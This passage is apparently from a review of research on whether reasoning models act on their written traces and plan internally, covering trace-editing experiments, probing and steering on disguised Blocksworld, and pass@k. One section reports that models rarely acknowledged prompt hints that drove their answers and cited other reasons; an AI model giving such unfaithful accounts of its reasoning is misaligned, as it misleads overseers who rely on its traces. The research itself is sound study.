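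Chen and colleagues used this difference to find out which parts of its tree a language model acts on. They scored positions with a formula that counts each side's unblocked pairs, threes and fours and also considers how close the pieces are to the center. They then compared four ways of predicting a model's move from these scores:

| Predictor | How it scores a first move | P | Q | Predicted move |
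|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | Minimax over the whole tree | −8 | 2 | Q |
| Myopic | The position right after the move | 6 | 4 | P |
| Discount, with weight 0.1 | 90% myopic score, 10% score from deeper in the tree | 4.6 | 3.8 | P |
| No-tree | Like myopic, but for every legal move, including ones the trace never mentions | 6 | 4 | P, unless an unmentioned move scores higher |

Each predictor turns its scores into probabilities, so a better move is more likely but not certain. With the myopic scores in the table, a model would choose move P 88% of the time.

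The myopic predictor did better than the full-tree predictor for all 13 models with enough data. When the two disagreed and one was right, the myopic predictor was right 1,236 times and the full-tree predictor 512 times. In the discount predictor, the weight on deeper positions fell to nearly zero for every model. The no-tree predictor did worst, so the moves listed in the trace did help predict the choice. In earlier research on people, by contrast, tree search predicted moves better than the myopic rule.

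Chen and colleagues conclude that the models ignore the deeper parts of their own search, but "ignore" is too strong for some of them. The scoring formula comes from research on people and may suit only shallow positions, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general formula fitted to each model. The myopic predictor again beat the full-tree predictor for every model, but the weight on deeper positions was no longer negligible for some: 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, 0.44 for the same model at medium effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In the P and Q example, any weight above one sixth is enough to change the choice to Q.

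The trees are also shallow. The 140 hand-annotated traces contain 800 first moves but only 186 replies and 164 moves beyond those, so most first moves have no reply. Minimax is unreliable on such a tree because the opponent's best reply may be missing, and a sensible player would also give its result little weight. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's predictions may become less accurate further ahead and that it may have learned to discount them.

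A myopic player can still notice the opponent's threats. It doesn't need to imagine the next move to see that three pieces in an open line should be blocked. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

### Removing branches from the trace

To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph by its role in the trace, the first move it belonged to and how far ahead it looked. The researchers removed selected paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model as if it had just written it, and made the model choose a move immediately. As a control, they made the same edits to the largest branch that the model had not chosen. The figures show how often the move changed in each of the three models:

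| Edit | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Then restore the paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Then also restore deeper paragraphs | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

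The models used what they had written about the move they chose. But even with the whole branch about that move removed from the trace, they made the same move in 40% to 68% of turns. In those turns, the board and the rest of the trace were enough for them to reach it again.

The results for deeper lookahead are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that deep lookahead has a negligible effect, since restoring the shallow paragraphs undid almost all the damage. But those paragraphs could include verdicts, such as a remark that a move looks strong, which the model may have reached by looking several moves ahead. If such a verdict stays in the trace, removing the lookahead behind it should make little difference.

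Restoring a shallow paragraph also reintroduces the move as an option, which might be enough for the model to choose it. A stronger test would insert a false claim into the deep lookahead, such as that the opponent has a winning reply, and then let the model choose a move. In this experiment, Chen and colleagues only removed and restored text.

### Falsified checks on the Tower of Hanoi

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, falsified parts of the models' reasoning traces. Both models solved the task, an adapted form of the Tower of Hanoi, about 95% of the time at high reasoning effort. The researchers found six main patterns of reasoning in the traces, including recognizing an analogy to something familiar, working strategically much as a person would, and searching systematically. A reasoning model may therefore search at some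 times and not at others, even on one kind of puzzle.

Within the strategic passages, the outcome depended on self-verification. The researchers corrected checks that the model had got wrong and corrupted checks that it had got right. A corrupted check might, for example, declare an illegal move legal. These edits affected whether the final solution was correct. Editing a check gives better evidence than deleting it, because the trace still contains a check at that point and only its content differs. If the model's solution did not depend on its checks, changing their results would have no effect on it.

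Earlier models could not check their own work reliably. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly et al. had GPT-4 criticize its own answers to number puzzles, graph coloring and planning problems, and its performance collapsed. Performance improved greatly when a reliable program checked the answers instead. Asking GPT-4 to try again after each rejection, without any criticism, kept most of that benefit, so the content of the criticism hardly mattered. The gpt-oss models seem to be able to check their own work in a way GPT-4 could not, which would help with planning whether or not a model also searches.

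The Tower of Hanoi study also traced verification to specific parts of the network. The gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many small networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The researchers measured how much of the effect on verification passed through each expert. A small set of experts had a strong influence, and the researchers could make a model verify by combining their outputs.

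Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, also report that verification depended on a small part of the network. They trained a model on Countdown with DeepSeek's method for R1, and found that disabling as few as three attention heads, the units that collect information from earlier tokens, could stop it from verifying its answers.

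### What an edit can prove

If changing a sentence in a reasoning trace changes the model's answer, the text at that point can influence the answer. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on that sentence, because the model might never have written the edited trace, and any interruption could disrupt its reasoning. Researchers therefore compare harmful edits with harmless ones. For example, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses paraphrases and random characters as well as fabricated facts and wrong continuations.

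A deletion that leaves the answer unchanged is even harder to interpret. The deleted sentence may have been irrelevant, or the model may have found the same information elsewhere or worked it out again. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. To measure the idea's full importance, researchers have to remove it each time it returns.

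The effect of an edit also depends on whether the model is allowed to continue reasoning afterward. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding the most important sentences in a trace. It used 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and working on ten difficult mathematics problems.

The researchers first stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, repeating this 100 times. Calculations shifted these answers more than other sentences did. The researchers then let the model continue to the end 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. Of the continuations that started before the sentence, they counted only those in which the model replaced it with one of a different meaning. In this test, sentences that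 set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that began a backtracking step, affected the answers most.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. In its trace, the model starts toward the answer 20, since each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The sentence that makes the model reconsider 20 may not contain any calculation, so it would hardly affect the answer if the model had to give one right after it. But without that sentence, the model might never do the calculation that gives 19.

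Chen and colleagues made their models answer immediately after each edit. This prevented the models from rewriting the missing text, but it also hid any influence that deep lookahead has on the rest of the trace. Their result concerns which parts of the trace a model uses to give its final move. Lookahead may have mattered earlier by leading the model to consider another move.

A trace also carries information forward in the model's activations, as well as in its text. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two ordinary language models solve school mathematics problems in writing. They then copied the activations at a single token into a run where the same model had to answer without showing steps. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one such transfer led to the right answer, including most cases where the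 written solution had been wrong.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried every token at about half of the model's layers and counted a problem as recovered if any attempt succeeded. Many successful transfers also made the model write out its reasoning, so they may have restored step-by-step reasoning rather than the solution itself. Still, the result is a reason not to judge what a model has worked out only by whether its text is correct.

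### When a model follows a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked when a model depends on what it has written. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, falsified one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, notice and correct it, or silently carry on as if the step had not been changed. The table shows how often the model followed the error. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

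| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning mostly doesn't affect the answer on easy questions but guides it on hard ones. In the clearest comparison, where every edit changed a number, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. This agrees with the theory of written steps and with the experiments that trained small models on traces swapped between problems, where accuracy collapsed only on long calculations.

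The statistical claim that difficulty matters far more than the type of edit is less convincing. On the same long expressions, a false statement in words misled Gemma in only 18.6% of cases, so the type of edit made a difference of 46 percentage points. Human readers also judged that many of the errors counted on BIG-Bench Hard were not real. In a random sample, they put the error rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, though this was still higher than on the easier tests.

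The third model in the table learned to reason from R1's traces, and it followed the planted errors much less often than the other two. This fits the explanation that reasoning models are better at catching mistakes. However, Jia and Mu selected its questions differently, which affects the comparison. It's also unclear how often the model noticed an error and how often it passed over it, because that split depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that labeled the outcomes.

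The crudest edit is to remove the whole trace. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a remark that the model had finished thinking. On 500 competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by about 10 points for three small models trained on R1's outputs, and by only about 5 for R1 itself. These losses probably understate the value of reasoning, because the prompt still asked for step-by-step work, which the models could do in the answer.

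### Traces that leave out what drove the answer

A model can also depend on something that doesn't appear in its trace. To test for this, researchers put a hint in the prompt and select the cases where the hint evidently changed the answer. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which reasoning models acknowledged such a hint less than 20% of the time. In the other cases, the models gave different reasons for the answer in their traces.

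An incomplete trace may still contain steps that the model needed, but it limits what researchers can learn just by reading it. If a model recognized a disguised Blocksworld problem without saying so, its trace would look like reasoning from unfamiliar rules. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often named the original domain in its traces, but it may also have recognized domains it did not name.

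### From a board game to a Blocksworld plan

The four-in-a-row study is the most direct test of whether models act on the search they write, but the game differs from PlanBench's Blocksworld problems. A player sees the opponent's reply to each move before choosing the next. In Blocksworld, the model has to write the entire plan in advance, and one illegal action makes the plan fail. A model can play a reasonable game by reacting to visible threats, but to write a valid plan of 20 actions, it has to know where every block will be after the first 19.

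Blocksworld also has no opponent, so minimax, which guards against the worst reply at each step, doesn't apply. A planner only has to find one sequence of moves that works. Lookahead can still help, as in Sussman's anomaly. Once C is on the table, a planner that judges only the next position has no reason to prefer moving B onto C over moving A onto B, since each achieves half of the goal. Looking one move further shows that B should move first, because it couldn't move with A on top of it.

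In Blocksworld, a model that always builds towers from the bottom up would make the right choice without looking ahead. Short-sightedness is therefore a much smaller handicap there than in four-in-a-row, provided that the model knows this routine and keeps track of the blocks. If the models in the tournament plan the same way elsewhere, they should do well in Blocksworld and badly in Sokoban, where some pushes can't be undone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's competition results roughly fit this pattern, though the best planner also did worse in Sokoban.

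Researchers could test whether a model relies on its written state tracking in Blocksworld by changing the recorded position of one block halfway through a long trace and letting the model continue. If the rest of the plan fits the false position, the model is using the written record. If it fits the true position, the model either has corrected the record or is tracking the blocks in its activations. Researchers can also alter activations, as *Fluid Representations In Reasoning Models* (2026) does by steering on Mystery Blocksworld.

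## Evidence from inside the network during planning

In Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means picking up a block. If a model works this out internally, its activations for "attack" should change while it reasons. Researchers can look for such changes in models whose weights are public, and can check whether the activations contain the later actions of a plan before the model writes them. Outsiders can't examine o1's activations, so all of this evidence comes from other models.

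### Probing, patching, steering and sparse autoencoders

A model with 30 billion parameters represents each token in each layer as a list of about 5,000 numbers, called activations. Researchers mainly use four methods to study them.

Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact, such as whether block B is clear, from the model's activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Ma and Rui (2026) also warn in *Where's the Plan?* that a flexible probe can score well by memorizing its training labels.

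Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the second output moves toward the first. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. Both methods need random or mismatched activations as a control, just as edits to written traces need a control.

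A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set. Individual features are often easier to interpret than individual activations. Like probes, sparse autoencoders show what a model represents but not whether the model uses it.

### QwQ-32B on renamed puzzles

The most direct study of disguised planning is *Fluid Representations In Reasoning Models*, by Dmitrii Kharlapenko and colleagues. It examines Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 Blocksworld problems with four blocks each. The researchers first compared several models:

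| Model | Plain | Mystery | Average tokens per Mystery problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% | 1,479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40% | 2% | 1,142 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% | 3,837 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% | 8,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% | 10% | 10,636 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 48% | 19% | 9,200 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 16,186 |

The first three models have no special training for long reasoning. QwQ's lead over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size and family, resembles o1-preview's lead over earlier models. But on the Mystery problems, GPT-4.1 beat both models trained on R1's outputs while writing less than half as much, so trace length alone doesn't explain the scores. Formatting errors lowered Nemotron's score on the plain problems.

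Kharlapenko and colleagues then wrote 14 more sets of names for the same actions and facts, which made 15 with the original, and later added five for comparison. QwQ's accuracy depended heavily on the words:

| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | QwQ's accuracy |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
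| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (the original) | 33% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

The study gives both 33% and 35% for the original names. The researchers think words from one coherent subject, such as gardening, are hardest to detach from their usual meanings, though the cooking words are an exception. The third set has a more specific problem because its words nearly reverse the real actions, with "release" meaning pick up and "grasp" meaning put down.

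With the random strings in the last row, QwQ wrote only about 2,000 tokens per problem and explicitly identified the puzzle as Blocksworld. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training data contained some version of the disguised test, and they excluded this set from the analysis that follows. For o1-preview, random strings were harder than the Mystery words, so how well a disguise works may depend on the model.

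### A vector for each action

The next step was to extract a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each action. At a given point in QwQ's trace, the researchers found every mention of a word such as "attack" in the preceding 100 tokens. They averaged the activations at those mentions in one layer, over many traces. Call this average r(attack). It still reflects a good deal that has nothing to do with the action, such as the general style of the text, so they subtracted the average for all four actions in the same set:

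v(attack) = r(attack) − ¼ [r(attack) + r(succumb) + r(overcome) + r(feast)]

The remaining vector captures whatever distinguishes "attack" from the other three. The researchers then averaged this vector with the ones for "illuminate", "plant" and every other word that meant picking up. Averaging should largely cancel out the peculiarities of each word, leaving what picking up has in common across all the sets.

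The vectors were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. As QwQ reasoned, the vectors for words from different sets that named the same action became more similar. Their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, which is typically when QwQ stopped examining single actions and began to build sequences of them. Vectors for different actions stayed less similar than those for the same action.

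Kharlapenko and colleagues also report that the vectors for different actions moved apart, with similarities below zero, and take this as a sign that the model was learning to distinguish the actions. Some of this separation follows from the arithmetic, because the four vectors in a set add up to zero after the subtraction. When one moves toward the shared vector for its action, the other three must on the whole move away from that shared vector.

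The same thing happened on plain Blocksworld. QwQ's vectors for "pick up" and the other ordinary names started with almost no similarity to the shared vectors and grew closer to them as it reasoned. The model therefore adapts its representations to the puzzle even when the puzzle uses words in their usual sense.

### Injecting late vectors into early reasoning

These changes might help QwQ solve the puzzle, or they might only accompany reasoning that works in some other way. To find out, the researchers took vectors from the 7,000-token point of 40 correctly solved puzzles and mixed them into QwQ's traces for 100 other puzzles, much earlier, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At each mention of an action or fact, they replaced the activations h with

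h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

and rescaled the result to the original length of h. If activations had only two numbers, with h = (3, 0) and v = (0, 3), the mixture would be (2, 1), and rescaling would make it about (2.7, 1.3). QwQ then continued its reasoning from there.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 14 sets of names:

| Layer | Vectors from the same set of names | Vectors averaged over all sets |
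|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 | +1.79 |
| 30 | +0.64 | +1.36 |
| 40 | +0.57 | +1.43 |
| 50 | +0.36 | +0.93 |

Injecting random vectors of matching length at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.36 points. All eight gains are positive. Three of them (both gains at layer 20 and the gain from the averaged vectors at layer 40) are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but none would be after correcting for eight comparisons.

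In the best single result, the averaged vectors produced a much larger gain, raising accuracy with the original Mystery names from 33% to 44%. But this figure comes from whichever of the four layers worked best for those names, and choosing the layer that way favors lucky results. Some other sets of names gained a point or two at most, even at their best layer.

In the earliest layers, random vectors helped too. The researchers suggest that noise there helps by weakening the ordinary meaning of a word like "attack", which interferes with planning. This would fit QwQ's poor results with the gardening words.

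Another control is harder to reconcile with the researchers' account. They shuffled the vectors, so that "attack" might receive the vector for stacking. In the middle layers, this lowered accuracy, as expected if each vector carries the meaning of a particular action. But from layer 30 on, the wrong vectors helped about as much as the right ones. The researchers, who ran this test on fewer layers and sets of names, suggest that all the action vectors share some useful component. If so, the gains in the later layers may have little to do with which action each vector represents.

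They also tried to undo the adaptation. Between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, they subtracted each word's own vector from its activations in layers 10 to 30. Accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower than when they subtracted shuffled vectors, with a standard error of about 1 point. QwQ's average accuracy over the 14 sets was about 25%, so the loss is a little more than a tenth of its correct solutions.

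A third experiment entirely replaced the activations for action and fact words with vectors built from the shared ones. QwQ did better with the correct vectors than with shuffled ones. Yet it remained reasonably accurate even when every action received the same vector, so it could evidently tell the actions apart in some other way, perhaps from the surrounding text.

These experiments modestly support the idea that the adapted representations help QwQ plan. The small effects are weak evidence against a larger role, because steering covered only 1,000 tokens of a trace that usually runs to about 16,000, and QwQ would have formed similar vectors a few thousand tokens later without it. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model in one domain, with simple interventions and limited ability to test other settings.

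### The same adaptation in the base model

In the result that matters most for explaining reasoning models, Kharlapenko and colleagues had QwQ's base model read the traces that QwQ had written. The base model's vectors for the disguised actions converged much as QwQ's did, only slightly more slowly.

The base model could therefore already attach a new meaning to a word before reward training turned it into QwQ, provided its context contained thousands of tokens of relevant discussion. It did not usually write such a discussion itself. Base models also appear to contain activation directions that reasoning models later use for backtracking.

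Adapting to the new names is not enough to solve the problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the same convergence in its own traces but solved only 8% of the Mystery problems. Similarly, GPT-4 solved only 10% when the prompt explained every disguised term. Solving a problem also requires finding a plan and keeping track of the objects while writing it out.

The researchers also tried steering the base model with QwQ's vectors. They saw no clear improvement, because the base model broke down on texts of this length. It is still unknown whether the base model could solve disguised problems if it had the right representations.

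### What reward changes in a tic-tac-toe player

Kharlapenko and colleagues followed activations through a single trace. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) tracked how activations changed as they trained three small models on tic-tac-toe with the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best move in each one.

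After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose a best move in about 76% of positions, up from 8%. The half-billion-parameter version rose from 0.4% to 42%, and Llama 3.2 1B from 8% to 27%. The models did as well on new positions as on those in the training set, so they had not simply memorized the answers.

The models had not learned the game's geometry either. Rotating or mirroring the board does not change the position, so a model should choose the corresponding move, but the largest model did so on only about 57% of pairs of boards. When Nagar and Tan drew the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

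They then examined this model's activations at the end of the prompt. They used sparse autoencoders to pick out features and drew a map on which boards with similar activations lie close together. They then measured how cleanly various properties separated the boards along the map's main axis. As a check, they trained probes directly on the activations. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

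| Property of the board | Separation before training | Separation after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced win | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At layer 12 of 28, where the separation figures were measured, the stage of the game became much more prominent. Whose turn it was became much less prominent at that layer, but was prominent again in later layers. Strategy and symmetry stayed weak throughout. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to rely more on facts already visible in the prompt, without developing ideas such as the fork, a move that creates two threats at once.

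The probes support the conclusion that training did not make strategic information easier to read from the activations. The evidence that the game's stage became more prominent is weaker, because it depends on the map, which can distort distances. In a simpler analysis without the map, turn again became less prominent, but the game's stage stayed about as prominent as before.

Activation patching showed where the model settles on a move. The researchers used 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. They copied activations from one board's run into the other's at layer 25, at the position where the model writes its answer. The model then played the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. When the activations came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's move in 12 cases. Copying at layers 13,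 17 or 21 had no effect. The answer therefore took its final form outside the part of the network that training visibly reorganized.

The main limitation is that Nagar and Tan read the activations before the model began reasoning, so they could not have detected strategic ideas that it worked out while writing its trace. Such a test would have missed QwQ's adaptation, which took thousands of tokens. Some traces do contain look-ahead. In one, the model reasoned that a move would force the opponent to block, then played it, and the move was optimal. But the model misdescribed the board in the same trace, so it is doubtful whether the written argument produced the move.

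### Plans that exist before the model writes them

A model might also form a plan in its activations and then merely write it down, in which case its traces would be a poor guide to how it plans. Many studies have used probes to find representations of future words or actions in a model's activations, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not sufficient evidence of planning. By their definition, the representation of a future word must cause the model to write both that word and an earlier context that the word fits. In Blocksworld, for example, a representation of "stack B on C" would have to make the model write "pick up B" first.

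An early study of Blocksworld does not meet that standard. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on a few hundred example plans and probed their activations on 400 problems the models had solved. At the first of six actions, a probe on Llama 2 correctly identified the block involved in the sixth action 51% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six block colors. The probes were more accurate closer to the action being predicted.

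The 51% may overstate how far ahead the model had planned. The sixth action places a block on top of another, and the prompt states which block ends up on which, so a probe could get many answers right from the model's representation of the goal.

Men and colleagues also hid the earlier actions from the model's attention and revealed them one at a time. Revealing the second action raised the probability of a correct sixth action by 0.24, which they take as proof that the model does more than prepare its next step. But a model without foresight would also need information about which blocks it had already moved.

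Newer work on reasoning models finds only short plans. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 cells, reasoning before it moved. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterward. Its accuracy in predicting the next five moves was highest before the reasoning, at about 7%, which is far above chance (0.1%) but far short of recovering a complete route.

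The share of the grid that a probe could reconstruct from the model's activations also fell, from about 75% before the reasoning to about 60% afterward. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from describing the surroundings to choosing the next move. They could not confirm that the model used the information the probes found. Patching a single layer had no effect, and they had to patch every layer at once to change the model's choices.

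Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used probes to track the final answer through whole reasoning traces. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. A probe on the smaller model predicted the answer no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then the probe's accuracy jumped above 90%.

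In another task, closer to planning, the model had to decide whether a chain of links connects two points in a graph. Here too, probes could not recover the answer from the activations until the model had written out a complete path or cycle. On easier questions, such as tests of general knowledge, the probes found a rough hint of the answer from the start. These models therefore seem to compute the answers to many-step problems as they write, as the theory of written steps would predict.

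### Rhymes that a model carries forward

Ma and Rui applied probing and patching to rhyming couplets. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model has to end the next line with a rhyming word such as "night". They tested 14 models from three families (Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3) and focused on the line break, the last token before the model begins the second line.

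In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a line ending in a different sound, such as "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the completions then rhymed with the other line. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In every other model, including the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect. Those models still drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they needed it, even though a probe could also find it at the line break.

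Ma and Rui traced Gemma's behavior to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Swapping only the information these heads carry produced 90% of the full effect. This looks more like carrying a requirement forward ("rhyme with fright") than choosing "night" in advance. The experiment also didn't test whether Gemma shaped the earlier part of the line to lead up to a chosen word, which Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires.

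Three large models contained the same information in these results, but only one of them used it at the point where the probe found it. A probe that finds a later action in a model's activations, as in the Blocksworld study, could therefore easily have found information the model does not use.

### A Sokoban network with an internal plan

The clearest case of planning inside a network comes from one that doesn't use language. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned Sokoban from reward alone, without example solutions or a search program. The network received pictures of the puzzle and chose one move at a time.

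The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each covering the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them store the plan. In one of these, a high number on a square means the network will push a box right when it reaches that square. Others represent pushes in other directions or the player's own path. A route that takes a box two squares down and two right appears as two high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

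To form a plan, the network first marks squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its connections then extend each path a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, tending to continue in a straight line. Walls contribute negative numbers. When a path runs into a wall, the same connections carry the negative number back along the path and erase its last steps, so another path can form in its place. If there are two complete routes, the stronger one suppresses the other.

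This is a form of backtracking, but it differs from the kind in A\* traces or a reasoning model's text. The network develops several paths at once and erases parts of them, whereas a written search has to try paths one after another.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these plan channels by wiping what the channels had stored from one move to the next. This reduced the number of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels, so the difference is not due to the number of channels wiped. Editing the channels that represent the movement of boxes and of the player made the network take a different move in 88% of cases. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks trained from different starting values.

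They used their understanding of the mechanism to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and its paths faded on larger ones. When they made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 by 40 board.

Training by reward can therefore produce a search-like procedure that nobody designed. But this network's structure makes such a procedure much easier to learn than it would be in a language model. The network applies the same computation to every square, so one rule for extending a path works everywhere on the board. It also runs its three layers three times per move and carries the result to the next move, which lets a path keep growing. It solved 4.7% more puzzles when given extra passes before the first move. A language model has no such loop inside a single pass and can continue a calculation only by writing tokens.

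### How closely these models resemble o1

QwQ-32B is the best stand-in for o1. It was trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces, and researchers have studied it on Mystery Blocksworld, the problems that made o1's planning results famous. If o1 works in a similar way, it gradually gives words such as "attack" and "craves" new meanings as it reasons, and earlier models failed partly because they wrote too little for this to happen. The comparison is far from exact, because QwQ solved about a third of the Mystery problems while o1-preview solved about half, and OpenAI's training method may differ from Alibaba's.

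OpenAI built both gpt-oss-20b and o1, so gpt-oss-20b's training may have more in common with o1's. But in the grid experiment, gpt-oss-20b chose one move at a time and could look at the board again before the next, so it had less need to look ahead than a model writing a whole Blocksworld plan.

The tic-tac-toe models were trained in broadly the same way as o1, but they are tiny and practiced only one game. Their results show that accuracy can rise greatly without strategic concepts becoming clearer at the end of the prompt. They don't show whether a larger model develops such concepts during a long trace. The experiments on the rhyme models and the fine-tuned Llama 2 provide little evidence about training for long reasoning, because in them the models wrote their output directly. The Sokoban network shows only that reward can create an internal planner in a suitable network.

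DeepSeek-R1 would be a more informative subject than any of these, and its weights and training method are public. Such experiments would take a lot of compute because the model is so large. Researchers could extract its vectors for disguised actions in Spanner, where it did well, and in Blocksworld, where it solved only three problems. If the vectors converged in both domains, R1's failures in Blocksworld would have to come from a later stage, such as finding the plan or keeping track of the blocks.

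## Comparisons of reasoning models with the models they were trained from

A reasoning model may plan better than its base model because training gave it a new ability or taught it to use one that the base model rarely showed. To find out which, researchers have let the base model try each problem many times to see whether it ever succeeds, and have compared what happens inside the two models.

### Pass@k

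The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 2% of attempts and the second in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

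| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 21% | 96% |
| After training by reward | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is thirty times as reliable on a single attempt, yet the base model can solve more of the test.

Since p is unknown, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct attempt. This probability is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

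Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Answers on the AIME exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A plan with more than a few actions is much harder to guess, because every action has to be legal, so pass@k should be a more reliable measure for planning than for mathematics.

### Base models that catch up

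Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models led on the first attempt, but their base models generally caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on new competition problems as its training continued:

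| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another reward-trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The base model solved those 19 and four others.

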